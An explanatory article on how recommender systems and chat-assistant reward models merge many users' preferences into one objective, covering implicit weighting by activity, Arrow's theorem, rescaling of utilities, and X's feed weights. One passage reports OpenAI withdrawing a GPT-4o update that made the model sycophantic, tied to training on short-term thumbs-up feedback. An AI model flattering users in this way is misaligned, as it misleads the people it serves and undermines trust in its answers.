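# Combining Different Users' Preferences into One Recommendation Objective

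## Why one objective has to serve many users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (posts, films, products) to show a person, and in what order. It computes a score for each item, called the objective, and ranks the items from highest score to lowest. Very often, one objective has to represent the preferences of many people. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) calls the general task preference aggregation, which means merging many people's separate preferences into one shared result, most often a ranking or a short list. Elections involve the same task, and many of the methods come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. Basu Roy's *Fairness and Robustness in Answering Preference Queries* lists web search, film and song recommendation, hiring and university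 admission among the uses of these methods.

Combining users' preferences is hard because users disagree. When they do, a single ranking serves some of them less well than a ranking of their own would, and the method of combining preferences determines which ones. Often nobody at the platform decided who would be worse served, and the outcome follows from the calculation.

### Where one ranking serves everyone

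A single objective most clearly has to serve many users when every visitor sees the same page. Reddit, a discussion site made up of many topic communities, long showed new accounts r/popular, a page of the posts with the most likes from across the site. Visitors who had not logged in also saw it, according to heise online's *More personalization*. In December 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that new users would no longer get r/popular. He complained that it showed "what is liked by the most active users on Reddit" (*Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*; see also The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025).

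Huffman was also promoting the personalised feeds that were to replace the page, so this is not a neutral measurement. An outside audit, *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. It drew on some 10,000 posts from snapshots of r/popular over 11 months and found that recent comments helped a post climb the page and stay there longer. The audit does not establish who wrote those comments, but someone who reads every day and never comments adds nothing to that signal.

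Everyone who opens a comment thread also sees the replies in the same default order unless they change the setting, and a trending list is usually the same for a whole country or topic. When a system has no record of a new user, it has to rely on what suited other people. Users with a long record can also opt out of personalization. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) explain in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling. A platform can meet this requirement with a chronological feed, but if it ranks by general popularity instead, everyone who chooses that option gets the same list.

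Chat assistants are also commonly trained with a single objective, even though every conversation is different. A reward model learns from people's comparisons to give each answer one score, and developers train the assistant to raise that score. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects that current practice averages the preferences it collects and treats disagreement as noise. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering. The company's explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), mentions users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. That is a different fault from disagreement among users, but OpenAI also conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

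### Utilities, rules and lotteries

*Utility* is a number for how good an item or outcome is for a user. If one film has a utility of 0.9 for someone and another has 0.3, that person prefers the first, and the gap shows how strongly. *Cardinal* preferences include this strength, while *ordinal* preferences give only the order. Platforms rarely observe either in full. A click on one headline over another shows at most which one the user prefers, and a like shows approval without comparing the item to any other.

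How utility is defined can determine which outcome has the highest total, even before fairness is considered. *Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz and Shah, 2020), a survey of research on residents' votes over public spending, gives the example of a town with $7 million and 3,000 residents. Two projects cost $3 million each, and 2,000 residents like both equally. Two others cost $2 million each, and each has its own 500 supporters. The town can fund both large projects, or one large project and both small ones. If a resident's utility is the number of funded projects they like, the first plan totals 4,000 and the second 3,000. If one liked project is enough to satisfy a resident, the totals are 2,000 and 3,000, so the second plan wins even though residents like the same projects as before.

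An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many users' preferences into one ranking, choice or score. One such rule adds up everyone's ratings. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) compares it with a rule that puts more weight on avoiding an option that leaves one person relatively dissatisfied, and notes that the two can produce different recommendations from the same ratings. The paper considers a language model that makes a recommendation for two people. If they don't specify a rule and the model returns a single answer, the choice of rule has been made for them. The same is true when the engineers of a ranking system average users' ratings out of habit.

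A *welfare function* is an aggregation rule that turns users' utilities into one number for the system to maximise. The most familiar one is the average. Others give some users' utilities a larger multiplier, called a welfare weight, before adding them up. An aggregation rule can also return a *lottery*, which assigns probabilities to items instead of choosing one. On a page that loads a million times a day, a lottery splits the traffic among the items roughly in proportion to their probabilities.

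Two further quantities measure the utility lost under a shared objective. *Group regret* is the utility a group would get from an objective made for it alone, minus the utility it gets from the shared one. The *price of fairness* is the share of the highest attainable average utility that a system gives up to serve some group better.

### One hundred users and three items

Suppose a page has room for one item at the top and serves 100 users, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. Each A user leaves 14 logged interactions and each B user leaves 9, so group A makes up 60% of the users but supplies 70% of the interactions (840 of 1,200). Item P is group A's favourite and worthless to group B, item Q is the reverse, and item R is a decent second choice for both.

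| Item | Utility to each A user | Utility to each B user | Average over users | Average over interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| Q | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.66** | 0.67 |

If we average over users, counting each person once, R scores 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.66 and P scores 0.60, so R ranks first. If we average over interactions instead, counting each line of the log once, R rises to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.67, but P rises to 0.70 and ranks first.

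That switch takes each B user from 0.6 to 0, while each A user gains 0.3. Under R, the group regret is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B; under P, it is 0 for A and 1.0 for B. Going back to R would lower the data average from 0.70 to 0.67, a price of fairness of about 4%. This price depends on which average is used. R already has the highest average over users, so choosing it loses nothing, while choosing P would lower that average from 0.66 to 0.60, or about 9%.

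The two calculations use the same utilities and differ only in the unit they count. Someone who averages over the rows of a log, as is natural, has chosen the second unit, perhaps without noticing. A's 70% then acts as an *implicit weight*, which is a weight that a group gets from its share of the data without anyone choosing it.

No random mix of P and Q matches R for both groups, because A would need P at least 70% of the time and B would need Q at least 60%. For example, showing each half the time gives both groups 0.5 on average, which is worse than R for each of them.

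The strength of preferences matters as much as their order. If R's utility drops to 0.1 for everybody, each group still ranks the items as before (P, R, Q for A and Q, R, P for B), but R's average falls to 0.10 and P wins by either count. A rule that uses only the orders cannot distinguish this case from the original.

The example's larger group is also its more active one, which is not always the case in real data. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) examined common benchmark datasets and labelled a user as niche when the items they interacted with were, on average, less popular than the median user's. Many niche users were highly active, and heavy users were less common among people with mainstream tastes. An average over logged interactions favours the most active users, who are not necessarily the majority, so in data like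 this it would shift weight towards niche users.

### What personalisation changes

The obvious remedy is to show different users different things. If group A sees P and group B sees Q, every user gets 1.0 and has no regret. Platforms have moved a long way in this direction. According to *Reddit introduces For You feed* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit launched a personalised For You feed on 28 October 2026, next to a Following feed of communities the user has already joined, and the app opens on whichever feed the user viewed last.

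Personalisation does not solve the problem for shared pages or new users, and it can also fail users with minority tastes. Each user reacts to only a small part of the catalogue, so the system predicts the rest from other people's behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) models this as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The system finds underlying patterns of taste in the table, keeps only those above a cut-off in strength, and uses them to predict every user's ratings. The paper proves that if a minority and a majority like entirely different items, and the cut-off falls between the strengths of the two groups' patterns, the system discards exactly the minority's preferences. It then recommends popular items to those users.

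The example of the 100 users shows how this can happen even with complete information. Suppose such a table holds all their true utilities, one row per person, and the model keeps only the strongest pattern. It then predicts about 0.47 for P, 0.43 for R and 0.18 for Q for a B user, so the system recommends P to all 40 of them. Differences in activity don't cause this, because each user counts once. With a second pattern, the model reproduces the table exactly and everyone gets their favourite. A group therefore gets its own feed only if the model has enough capacity to represent its taste, and the strongest patterns use that capacity first.

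Real recommenders keep far more than one pattern, but they also have far more tastes to fit. Using records from Goodreads, a site where readers log their books, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model to suggest young-adult titles from 2015 based on what people had read before. It suggested mostly popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones. *Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated a market with a single recommender and likewise found much lower utility for niche consumers than for mainstream ones. The Goodreads result is better evidence because simulated consumers behave as their designers specified, but it concerns only one model and one genre.

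Many personalised feeds rank posts using weights that are the same for every user, and even perfect predictions would not change that. X, formerly Twitter, predicts how likely a viewer is to like, repost or reply to a post, and ranks posts by a weighted sum of those probabilities, *S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the predicted chance of reaction *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the predictions as forecasting and the weights as the platform's own judgment. The probabilities differ between viewers, but a reply counts for the same number of likes whether the viewer enjoys arguments or avoids them.

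The example with P, Q and R assumes most of what a platform would have to work out. The platform must decide whether to count people, interactions or something else. It needs a source for the 0.7 and the 0.6, and it is far from obvious that a unit of utility for an A user equals a unit for a B user. It also has to choose a rule for combining utilities, and averaging is only one of many. A real system has to estimate utilities from clicks and comparisons, and users who work out how it does so may start to click differently. A margin of 0.03 between invented items doesn't show how often the group with the most data changes a real ranking in its favor, or what would be given up to prevent that.

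## Deciding whose preferences count and how to count them

Averaging preferences requires choosing a population and a unit to count. For the page with P, Q and R, the population was the 100 current users, and the unit was either the person or the logged interaction. A platform can choose other populations and units, and each of the three items comes first under some of these choices.

### Which people belong in the average

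Current users are the easiest people to include because the platform has a record of their behavior. It has little data on people who tried the service and gave up on it, and none on people who never joined, even if it hopes to attract them.

The suppliers of the items have interests too. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (Li, 2023) gives the example of hotel booking, where travellers want somewhere affordable and convenient, hotels want a higher profit margin, and the booking site wants more hotels to join. Li treats users' satisfaction as the precondition for the rest and says that developers have mainly focused on it. Developers can still account for creators' interests in a later adjustment. X computes its ranking score from viewers' predicted reactions, but a separate step can lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around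 15th place, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the code X published in August 2026.

A system can also affect people who don't use it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply their analysis to kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, where the people affected by a decision may not be the ones whose preferences trained the model. A news feed can likewise affect non-users, such as the subject of a false rumour. Its logs don't record their preferences, so a platform that wants to count those preferences has to ask these people what they want or protect them with a separate rule.

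### People, visits, clicks or money

The unit counted matters as much as the population. Suppose that each A user visits the example page twice a week and each B user three times, and that advertisers pay $1 for an A user and $3 for a B user. Suppose also that 100 people who don't yet use the page share group B's tastes.

| What the average counts | Weight of A | Weight of B | Top item and its average |
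|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 60% | 40% | R (0.66) |
| Logged interactions | 70% | 30% | P (0.70) |
| Visits | 50% | 50% | R (0.65) |
| Advertising revenue | 33% | 67% | Q (0.67) |
| Current and potential users | 30% | 70% | Q (0.70) |

R ranks first when group A's weight is between about 36% and 67%, P when it is higher, and Q when it is lower.

A platform can also favor creators who pay it. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the author's subscription status as an input. The release doesn't show how much difference this makes.

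### The implicit weight of a group

The 70% and 30% in the second row follow from a short formula. Let a group make up a share *s* of a service's *N* users, and let each member supply *d* rows of data on average. The group then supplies *N* × *s* × *d* rows. If the average over all users is *D* rows, the whole log has *N* × *D*. Dividing the first number by the second gives the group's implicit weight:

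*w* = *s* × *d* / *D*

In the example, *D* is 0.60 × 14 + 0.40 × 9 = 12. Group A's weight is therefore 0.60 × 14/12 = 0.70, and group B's is 0.40 × 9/12 = 0.30. A later section covers choosing such weights deliberately.

A group's weight differs from its share of the users only if its members are more or less active than average. Large differences in activity between individuals do no harm of this kind if heavy and light users have the same tastes, but even a modest difference can do harm if activity and taste are correlated. With 60 A users and 40 B users, P overtakes R once A users are more than a third more active than B users. In the example, they are 56% more active.

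Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a closely related result for reward models. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, and that the training questions match those the model will receive in use. Under these assumptions, a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws one labeller, with chances proportional to each person's share of the labels on that question, and adopts that labeller's choice. A group's weight can therefore vary by subject. For example, people who supply most of the labels on medical questions have most of the influence over medical answers, whatever their share of the whole dataset. They note that training from human feedback "already fixes λ [the labellers' weights] implicitly through who enters the labeling pool".

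### Silent users and very active ones

User activity is very unequal in real data. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) reports that the median user was 3.56 times as active as the user at the tenth percentile in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and 6.63 times as active in Open e-commerce, a set of shopping records. These ratios leave out the heaviest users, who add the most to a total. *VK-LSVD* (2026) reports that a small fraction of users accounts for most of the engagement in a dataset of short-video viewing on the Russian social network VK.

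*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, the niche-taste study from the previous section, reports that highly active users with niche tastes were roughly a quarter of all users in its three datasets and supplied 38.5–44.5% of the interactions. By the formula, each of them had about 1.5 to 1.8 times the weight of an average user.

Someone who never rates or clicks has no weight. *Equality of Voice*, by Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, treats Twitter's trending topics as an election repeated every few minutes, in which using a hashtag counts as a vote. In its 2017 data, covering about 15 million American users, an average of 0.052%, or about 7,800 people, took part in any one round. Only 35% of them cast just one vote each, and the rest cast more. Most trending topics had the support of less than 0.001% of all users, or fewer than 150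 people. The data came from a 1% sample of tweets, so true participation was probably higher. On a Norwegian news site, where the researchers had full reading records, 4.54% of readers opened at least one story on a given day.

Their remedy is to give every user one ballot, including the silent ones. They infer each person's ranking of the candidates from past behaviour and combine the ballots by single transferable vote (explained in a later section). This removes the advantage of voting repeatedly, but a silent user's ballot is a prediction. It is likely to be least accurate for people with the least recorded behaviour, because other people's behaviour fills the gaps.

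A group's implicit weight can also look reasonable when some of its members aren't counted. If half of the B users log nothing and the other half log 18 interactions each, the group still averages 9 per user and keeps its 30%. All of that weight then comes from the 20 active users, whose tastes may differ from those of the other 20.

### Items that people never saw

People can react only to what a system has shown them. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) found that 80% of interactions went to the most popular 21.1% of items in KuaiRec, 34.8% in Yahoo! R3 and 54.5% in Coat, three common datasets. Some items attract more reactions because people like them better and others because more people saw them, and a count of interactions can't separate these causes.

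If the example page has shown only P for a year, the log contains no clicks by B users on Q. An engineer who fills the empty cells with zeros records Q as worthless to B users, who would value it at 1.0. Counting each person once would not correct this, because the error is in the utilities, not the weights. The platform would have to show Q to some B users to learn how they value it, a form of targeted data collection discussed later.

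### Annotators who stand in for users

The people who compare answers for a chat assistant's reward model often don't represent its users. Many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, who are sometimes the developer's employees, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). In one such pool, 89.1% of annotators identified as male and the median age was 26. If men were half of an assistant's users and every annotator labelled equally often, the other half of users would get about 11% of the weight in the preference data instead of 50%.

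*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building such a dataset to running a survey, where a narrow or undisclosed sample can bias the result. Meta's Community Alignment dataset comes closer to a planned survey because its makers recruited about 15,000 participants in five countries through the polling company YouGov. *PALMs* (2026) turned the dataset's records into 582,675 preference pairs, with 33% from India, 18% from the United States, 17% from Italy and 16% each from Brazil and France.

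*PALMs* trains a separate model for each country, so these shares don't matter there. In a single model trained on all the pairs, India would have a third of the weight, compared with a fifth if the five countries counted equally and about two-thirds if their inhabitants did. Researchers would still have to choose between these two weightings, however carefully they recruited participants.

### What a feed formula adds

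X's feed score is a weighted sum of a viewer's predicted reactions. Bekavac and Mayer report that all 30 weights defaulted to 0.0 in the 2025 code, so outsiders could see which reactions the system predicted but not which it rewarded. The August 2026 code contains working values. Antipov lists 0.4 for opening a post, 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link, as well as −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report. These values change often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a later release, gives 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested".

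Adding up such scores across viewers, as a shared trending list might, gives more weight to people who react more. Suppose users reply only to items they enjoy, and users in group A reply three times as often as users in group B for the same enjoyment. With reply rates in place of interactions, the formula for the implicit weight shows that group A's weight rises from 60% to 82%.

The kind of reaction matters too. Suppose instead that both groups react to a favourite item 5% of the time, but A users reply and B users press "like". With the August weights, each A user's enjoyment adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the item's score, and each B user's adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Group A then has 94% of the weight, even though both groups enjoy their favourites equally and react equally often.

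X's personalised feed ranks posts for one viewer at a time, so it doesn't add viewers together like this. If a quiet user were half as likely to react to every post, every score would halve and the order would stay the same. Active users gain their influence earlier, during training, because they supply more of the examples the model learns from. According to Antipov, X's developers explain in the code that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. Very active users' habits therefore have the most effect on the quiet users whom the model groups with them.

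Quiet users also leave weaker signals, such as viewing time. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, predicted viewing time has a weight of 0.004 per second, so 125 seconds add as much to a score as a like predicted with certainty.

Each reaction's weight is multiplied by its predicted probability, so its effect depends on both. A report's weight is 468 times the size of a like's (234 versus 0.5), but the average predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. On average, then, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes spread after the release, but it compares only the weights.

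### Whether active users should count for more

There is a reasonable case for giving more weight to more active users. A bad ranking affects someone who opens the page every day more often than someone who rarely visits. If every visit matters equally, whoever makes it, the system should maximise the average over visits, and frequent visitors should have more weight. Activity may also indicate how strongly people care, which weighting each person equally ignores. A person who reads everything on a subject probably cares about it more than someone who reads one article a year.

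This argument is stronger for counting visits than for counting clicks, since people differ in how much they click during a visit they enjoy. Activity also depends on free time and habit. Someone with ten spare minutes a day may value those minutes more than someone who scrolls all evening does.

Past service also affects how active users are and who benefits from improvements. The Chinese shopping app Taobao tested a feature that brings back products its ranking model had scored highly but never shown. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) reports that a measure of how often users discovered new product categories rose by 8.91 percentage points among the most active users and fell by 0.03 points among the least active. The feature draws on products ranked for each user over the previous 30 days, so it had little to offer people who rarely opened the app. According to the paper, discovery isn't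 the main goal for light users, whom Taobao serves in other ways. The test shows how an improvement can mainly benefit people who already use a service heavily, though it doesn't show that light users wanted more discovery.

If poor service also makes people less active, averaging over interactions can favor whatever the page already shows. Suppose B users log 12 interactions each while the page shows R but only 3 while it shows P, and A users log 14 either way. With R on the page, group A's weight is 840/1,320, or 64%, and R stays first. With P on the page, it is 840/960, or 88%, and P stays first. To estimate how much of an activity gap it has caused, a platform could improve the page for a random sample of light users and check whether they start to use it more.

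## Putting different users' preferences on a common scale

Even when a platform counts every person once, some people can have more influence than others because people use scales differently. Suppose the B users on the example page halve all their scores, so Q drops from 1.0 to 0.5 and R from 0.6 to 0.3. The averages over users become P 0.60, R 0.54 and Q 0.20. P replaces R at the top, although nobody's taste or activity has changed. Halving a user's scores has the same effect on the ranking as halving that user's weight, so group A's share of the total weight rises from 60% to 75%. R stays first only while the B users' scale is between 0.75 and about 2.6 times the A users' scale.

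Some raters use more of the scale than others. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of scientific peer review, where junior reviewers may keep to "weak accept" and "weak reject" while others often give definitive verdicts. Whether a paper is accepted can then depend on who reviewed it.

A platform can't simply correct for this, because it can't tell from the ratings why a B user gave a 0.5. The user may love Q but rate cautiously, or may care about the page only half as much as an A user does.

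Economists measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another from their choices between lotteries. If a B user is indifferent between R for certain and a 60% chance of Q with a 40% chance of P, then R lies 60% of the way from P to Q on that user's scale. The resulting values, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, have no natural zero or unit. Utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 for P, R and Q describe the same preferences as 0, 0.3 and 0.5, or as 10, 16 and 20. The sum of two users' utilities is therefore meaningless until someone decides how their units correspond.

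### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparing utilities between people made no sense, and in 1951 he asked what a rule could do with their rankings alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he imposed, which in terms of the example page are these:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives an answer whatever rankings the users have.
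- **Social ordering:** the answer is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every user prefers P to R, the shared ranking puts P above R.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no user whose strict preferences the shared ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the shared ranking of P and R depends only on how each user ranks P against R. Opinions about Q make no difference to it.

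Arrow proved that with three or more items, no rule meets all five conditions. For example, majority voting on each pair of items can produce a cycle. If three users rank the items P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, two of them prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) explains that this result means only that every non-dictatorial rule does something unreasonable for *some* configuration of preferences, which a given platform may never encounter. Majority voting produces no cycle on the example page, where 60 of the 100 users rank P over R over Q. The items there also fit on a line from P through R to Q, and everyone likes an item less the further it is from their favourite. These preferences are called single-peaked, and they can't produce cycles as long as the number of voters is odd. The problem on the example page is that majority voting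 uses only the order of each user's preferences, so it picks P however good a second choice R is.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when each user reports the strength of their preferences on a full cardinal scale, if nothing links one user's scale to another's. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, sets the two theorems side by side. The impossibility remains because independence lets the rule use only two numbers per user when it compares P with R. If the user's zero and unit are arbitrary, a B user's 0 and 0.6 could also be 0 and 0.01, or 0 and 1,000, so the rule can use only their order. Comparing gains takes at least three measurements, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*.

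To use the strength of users' preferences, a platform can link their scales, or give up independence and use Q to help calibrate the comparison of P and R.

### What comparable gains and comparable levels permit

Linking the scales can mean different things, and each supports a different rule.

| What is comparable between users | What remains arbitrary | Rule it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each user's zero and unit | Only dictatorship, if Arrow's other conditions hold |
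| Gains and losses | Each user's zero | The sum or average |
| Levels (who is better off) | The size of any gain | Maximin |
| Gains and levels | One zero and unit for all | Both of these, and others |

Maximin picks the item with the highest minimum rating across users, which on the example page is R, with a minimum of 0.6. Suppose every B user now adds 1 to all three ratings. Each item's average over users rises by 0.4, so R still has the highest average. But maximin switches to P, because both groups now appear to get 1.0 under P, while the A users get only 0.7 under R. Maximin therefore needs all users' scales to have the same zero point, which averaging doesn't require.

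The reverse happens if everyone's utilities are squared. R is then worth 0.49 to an A user and 0.36 to a B user, which averages 0.44, so P has the higher average, 0.60. R still wins under maximin, because squaring positive numbers keeps them in the same order, so the same users are worst off.

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that these examples hold more generally. They kept independence, required the rule to ignore users' names, and used a slightly stronger Pareto condition. If only gains are comparable, the sum is the only rule that meets these conditions. If only levels are comparable, and users who are indifferent between all the options have no influence, then in conflicts between two users the rule must either always side with the worse-off user or always side with the better-off one. Ruling out the second leaves leximin, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off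 user.

Critics often object that the sum ignores how utility is distributed, and that maximin lets a tiny gain for one person outweigh large losses for many. On this analysis, both faults come partly from what the rules assume about measurement. A planner who can't compare people's utility levels can't identify the worst-off person, and one who can't compare gains can't tell that a gain is tiny. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought that anyone who accepts one kind of comparison has little reason to refuse the other.

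Star ratings give a common scale if four stars means the same to everybody. A platform can then rank items by their median rating, which satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. On the example page, P's median is 1.0 and R's is 0.7, whether or not the B users mark at half strength. The median resists cautious marking, but here it does so by giving the majority its favourite. If people have very different thresholds for awarding four stars, however, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

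Users' utilities can be multiplied instead of added when every utility is positive and has a true zero, so that only the unit is arbitrary. Baccelli notes that such rules keep independence without assuming that users' scales are comparable. With 0.01 in place of the zeros in the example, the geometric averages are 0.66 for R, 0.16 for P and 0.06 for Q. Halving all the B users' numbers multiplies each average by the same factor, about 0.76, so the order stays the same. However, this method requires a true zero, which a click or a star rating doesn't supply.

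### The same conditions in collaborative filtering

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that personalised recommenders face a version of this problem too, since collaborative filtering also merges many users' signals into a ranking. In *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000) applied Arrow-style conditions to that step. They required a method to handle any set of ratings, respect unanimous preferences, order two items using only the ratings of those two, and give the same order if a user shifts or stretches their personal scale. The only methods that meet all four conditions rank items as one other person does, and this "nearest neighbour" takes the place of Arrow's dictator.

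A system can't blend several neighbours' opinions and keep all of these conditions, but it can blend them if it gives up at least one. It can average ratings at face value, which treats users' stars as comparable, or standardise each user's ratings first, which breaks independence because a user's other ratings then affect the comparison. The result doesn't cover how accurate the predictions are. Following one person is less worrying here than on a shared page, since each user can have a different neighbour with similar tastes.

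### Rescaling every user from 0 to 1

The most common way of giving up independence is to rescale each user's utilities so that their worst item gets 0 and their best gets 1:

*s*(*x*) = (*u*(*x*) − worst) / (best − worst)

On the example page, rescaling turns the B users' 0, 0.3 and 0.5 back into 0, 0.6 and 1, and R returns to 0.66 and first place. Rescaling also limits how much a user can change the result by exaggerating, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes. Without it, a single B user who reported 100 for Q would raise Q's average from 0.40 to 1.39 and put Q first.

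Adding up utilities rescaled in this way is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that it is the only rule satisfying a weakened set of Arrow's conditions. They mainly changed the independence condition, so the shared ranking no longer has to ignore how intense people's preferences are. An earlier theorem by John Harsanyi also led to a weighted sum of utilities but did not specify the weights.

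Baccelli seems right to reject Dhillon and Mertens's view that their theorem proves social choice doesn't need comparisons between people. The rule still compares how far up each person's own range an item lies. R, for example, is 70% of the way up an A user's range and 60% of the way up a B user's. These proportions don't depend on anyone's unit, so computing them doesn't require a common scale, but adding them together is a decision to treat everyone's full range as equally important.

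The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it needs each user's best and worst items, and most users have rated very few. Suppose everyone agrees that five films are worth 0, 2, 5, 6 and 10. Half of the users have rated only the films worth 0, 2 and 5, and the other half have rated those worth 0, 2, 6 and 10. After rescaling, the film worth 5 scores 1.0 and the film worth 6 scores 0.6, so the system reverses a preference that everyone shares. Allouah and colleagues prove that reasonable methods can't reliably recover even unanimous preferences if they rescale each user's ratings separately.

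The films that both halves rated can be used to align their scales. Both rated the films worth 0 and 2, and the gap between those films is 0.4 of the first half's range but only 0.2 of the second's. Doubling the second half's numbers aligns the scales and moves the film worth 6 to 1.2, above the film worth 5. Allouah and colleagues built a voting method that recovers unanimous preferences if every two voters have both scored at least one pair of items, each giving the two items different scores, and if each item has been scored by enough voters. This guarantee assumes that people agree. When two users give different gaps to the same pair, their shared ratings aren't enough to tell whether they differ in rating style or in taste.

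### The price of rescaling

Suppose Q becomes unavailable. For an A user, P is now the best item and R the worst, so P gets 1 and R gets 0. For a B user, the scores are reversed. The rescaled averages are 0.60 for P and 0.40 for R, so P wins, even though Q would not have ranked first and no user's opinion of P or R has changed. The original averages still favour R by 0.66 to 0.60. With only two items left, every user's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so relative utilitarianism becomes a majority vote and the strength of users' preferences no longer affects the result.

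Adding an item can do the same. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with the observation that rescaling is sensitive even to dominated options, meaning ones that nobody would choose over some other available item. Suppose the page gains an item T that A users value at 0 and B users value at −1. Everybody prefers R to T, but T doubles the range of the B users' utilities. Rescaling then shrinks their gap between P and R from 0.6 to 0.3, and it halves their influence on the choice among the other items. The averages become 0.80 for P and 0.74 for R.

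Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, show that some such drawback is unavoidable. They distinguish two requirements that people often treat as one and call independence. The first is that the ranking of the items on a menu shouldn't depend on what people think of items that aren't on it. The second, menu independence, is that removing an item shouldn't change the ranking of the rest. No rule can satisfy both if it also treats users alike, follows unanimous preferences and ranks lotteries consistently.

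Each can be kept if the other is weakened slightly. Peitler and Schlag call an item comparable to a set of others if every user is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, so that it doesn't extend anyone's range. If menu independence has to hold only when the removed items are comparable to the rest, the resulting rule is to rescale each user's utilities over the current menu and add them. Removing Q can change the winner because Q isn't comparable to P and R. A B user values Q at 1.0 but values no lottery over P and R at more than 0.6.

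If they instead relax the other requirement in the same way, they get a rule that rescales preferences over every possible item, available or not. The ranking of P and R then stays the same when Q sells out. This seems the better choice for a page whose items change, but the platform has to know what people think of items it isn't offering. It must also decide which items count as possible, and this affects the ranking, since including T in the catalogue would put P first. Peitler and Schlag warn that planners who can tailor the context to each application could justify almost any choice.

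Their theorems also assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible items for *n* users, or 204 for the example page. With fewer than 2*n* + 1 items, other rules satisfy the same conditions. A film service with millions of subscribers and thousands of titles has far too few items, so it can use either form of rescaling but can't cite these theorems to rule out other rules.

### Mild and desperate preferences

Peitler and Schlag begin their argument against ignoring absent options with an example by Pearce. Someone has to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x. The chooser then learns that those four would get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. Rescaling each child's preferences over x and y alone gives x four points and y one, so x is chosen and the fifth child dies, while the others get one extra toy each.

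If we add four options, in each of which a different one of the other children dies and everyone else gets 1,001 toys, those four children's scales stretch, even though none of the new options is available. Losing one toy now lowers each of their scores only slightly, while x still lowers the fifth child's score by nearly the whole range. The totals are 4 for x and almost 5 for y. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it "an unfortunate idea" to impose independence on every ethical method of aggregation, and this example is a good reason to agree.

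Rescaling reaches the right answer in this example only because the possibilities include something equally terrible for every child. Without such an option, one toy more or less would count for as much as a life. A recommender's catalogue may well lack such extremes for most of its users. If a post exposes a few people to harassment and mildly amuses everyone else, rescaling can stretch the amusement to the same range as the harm.

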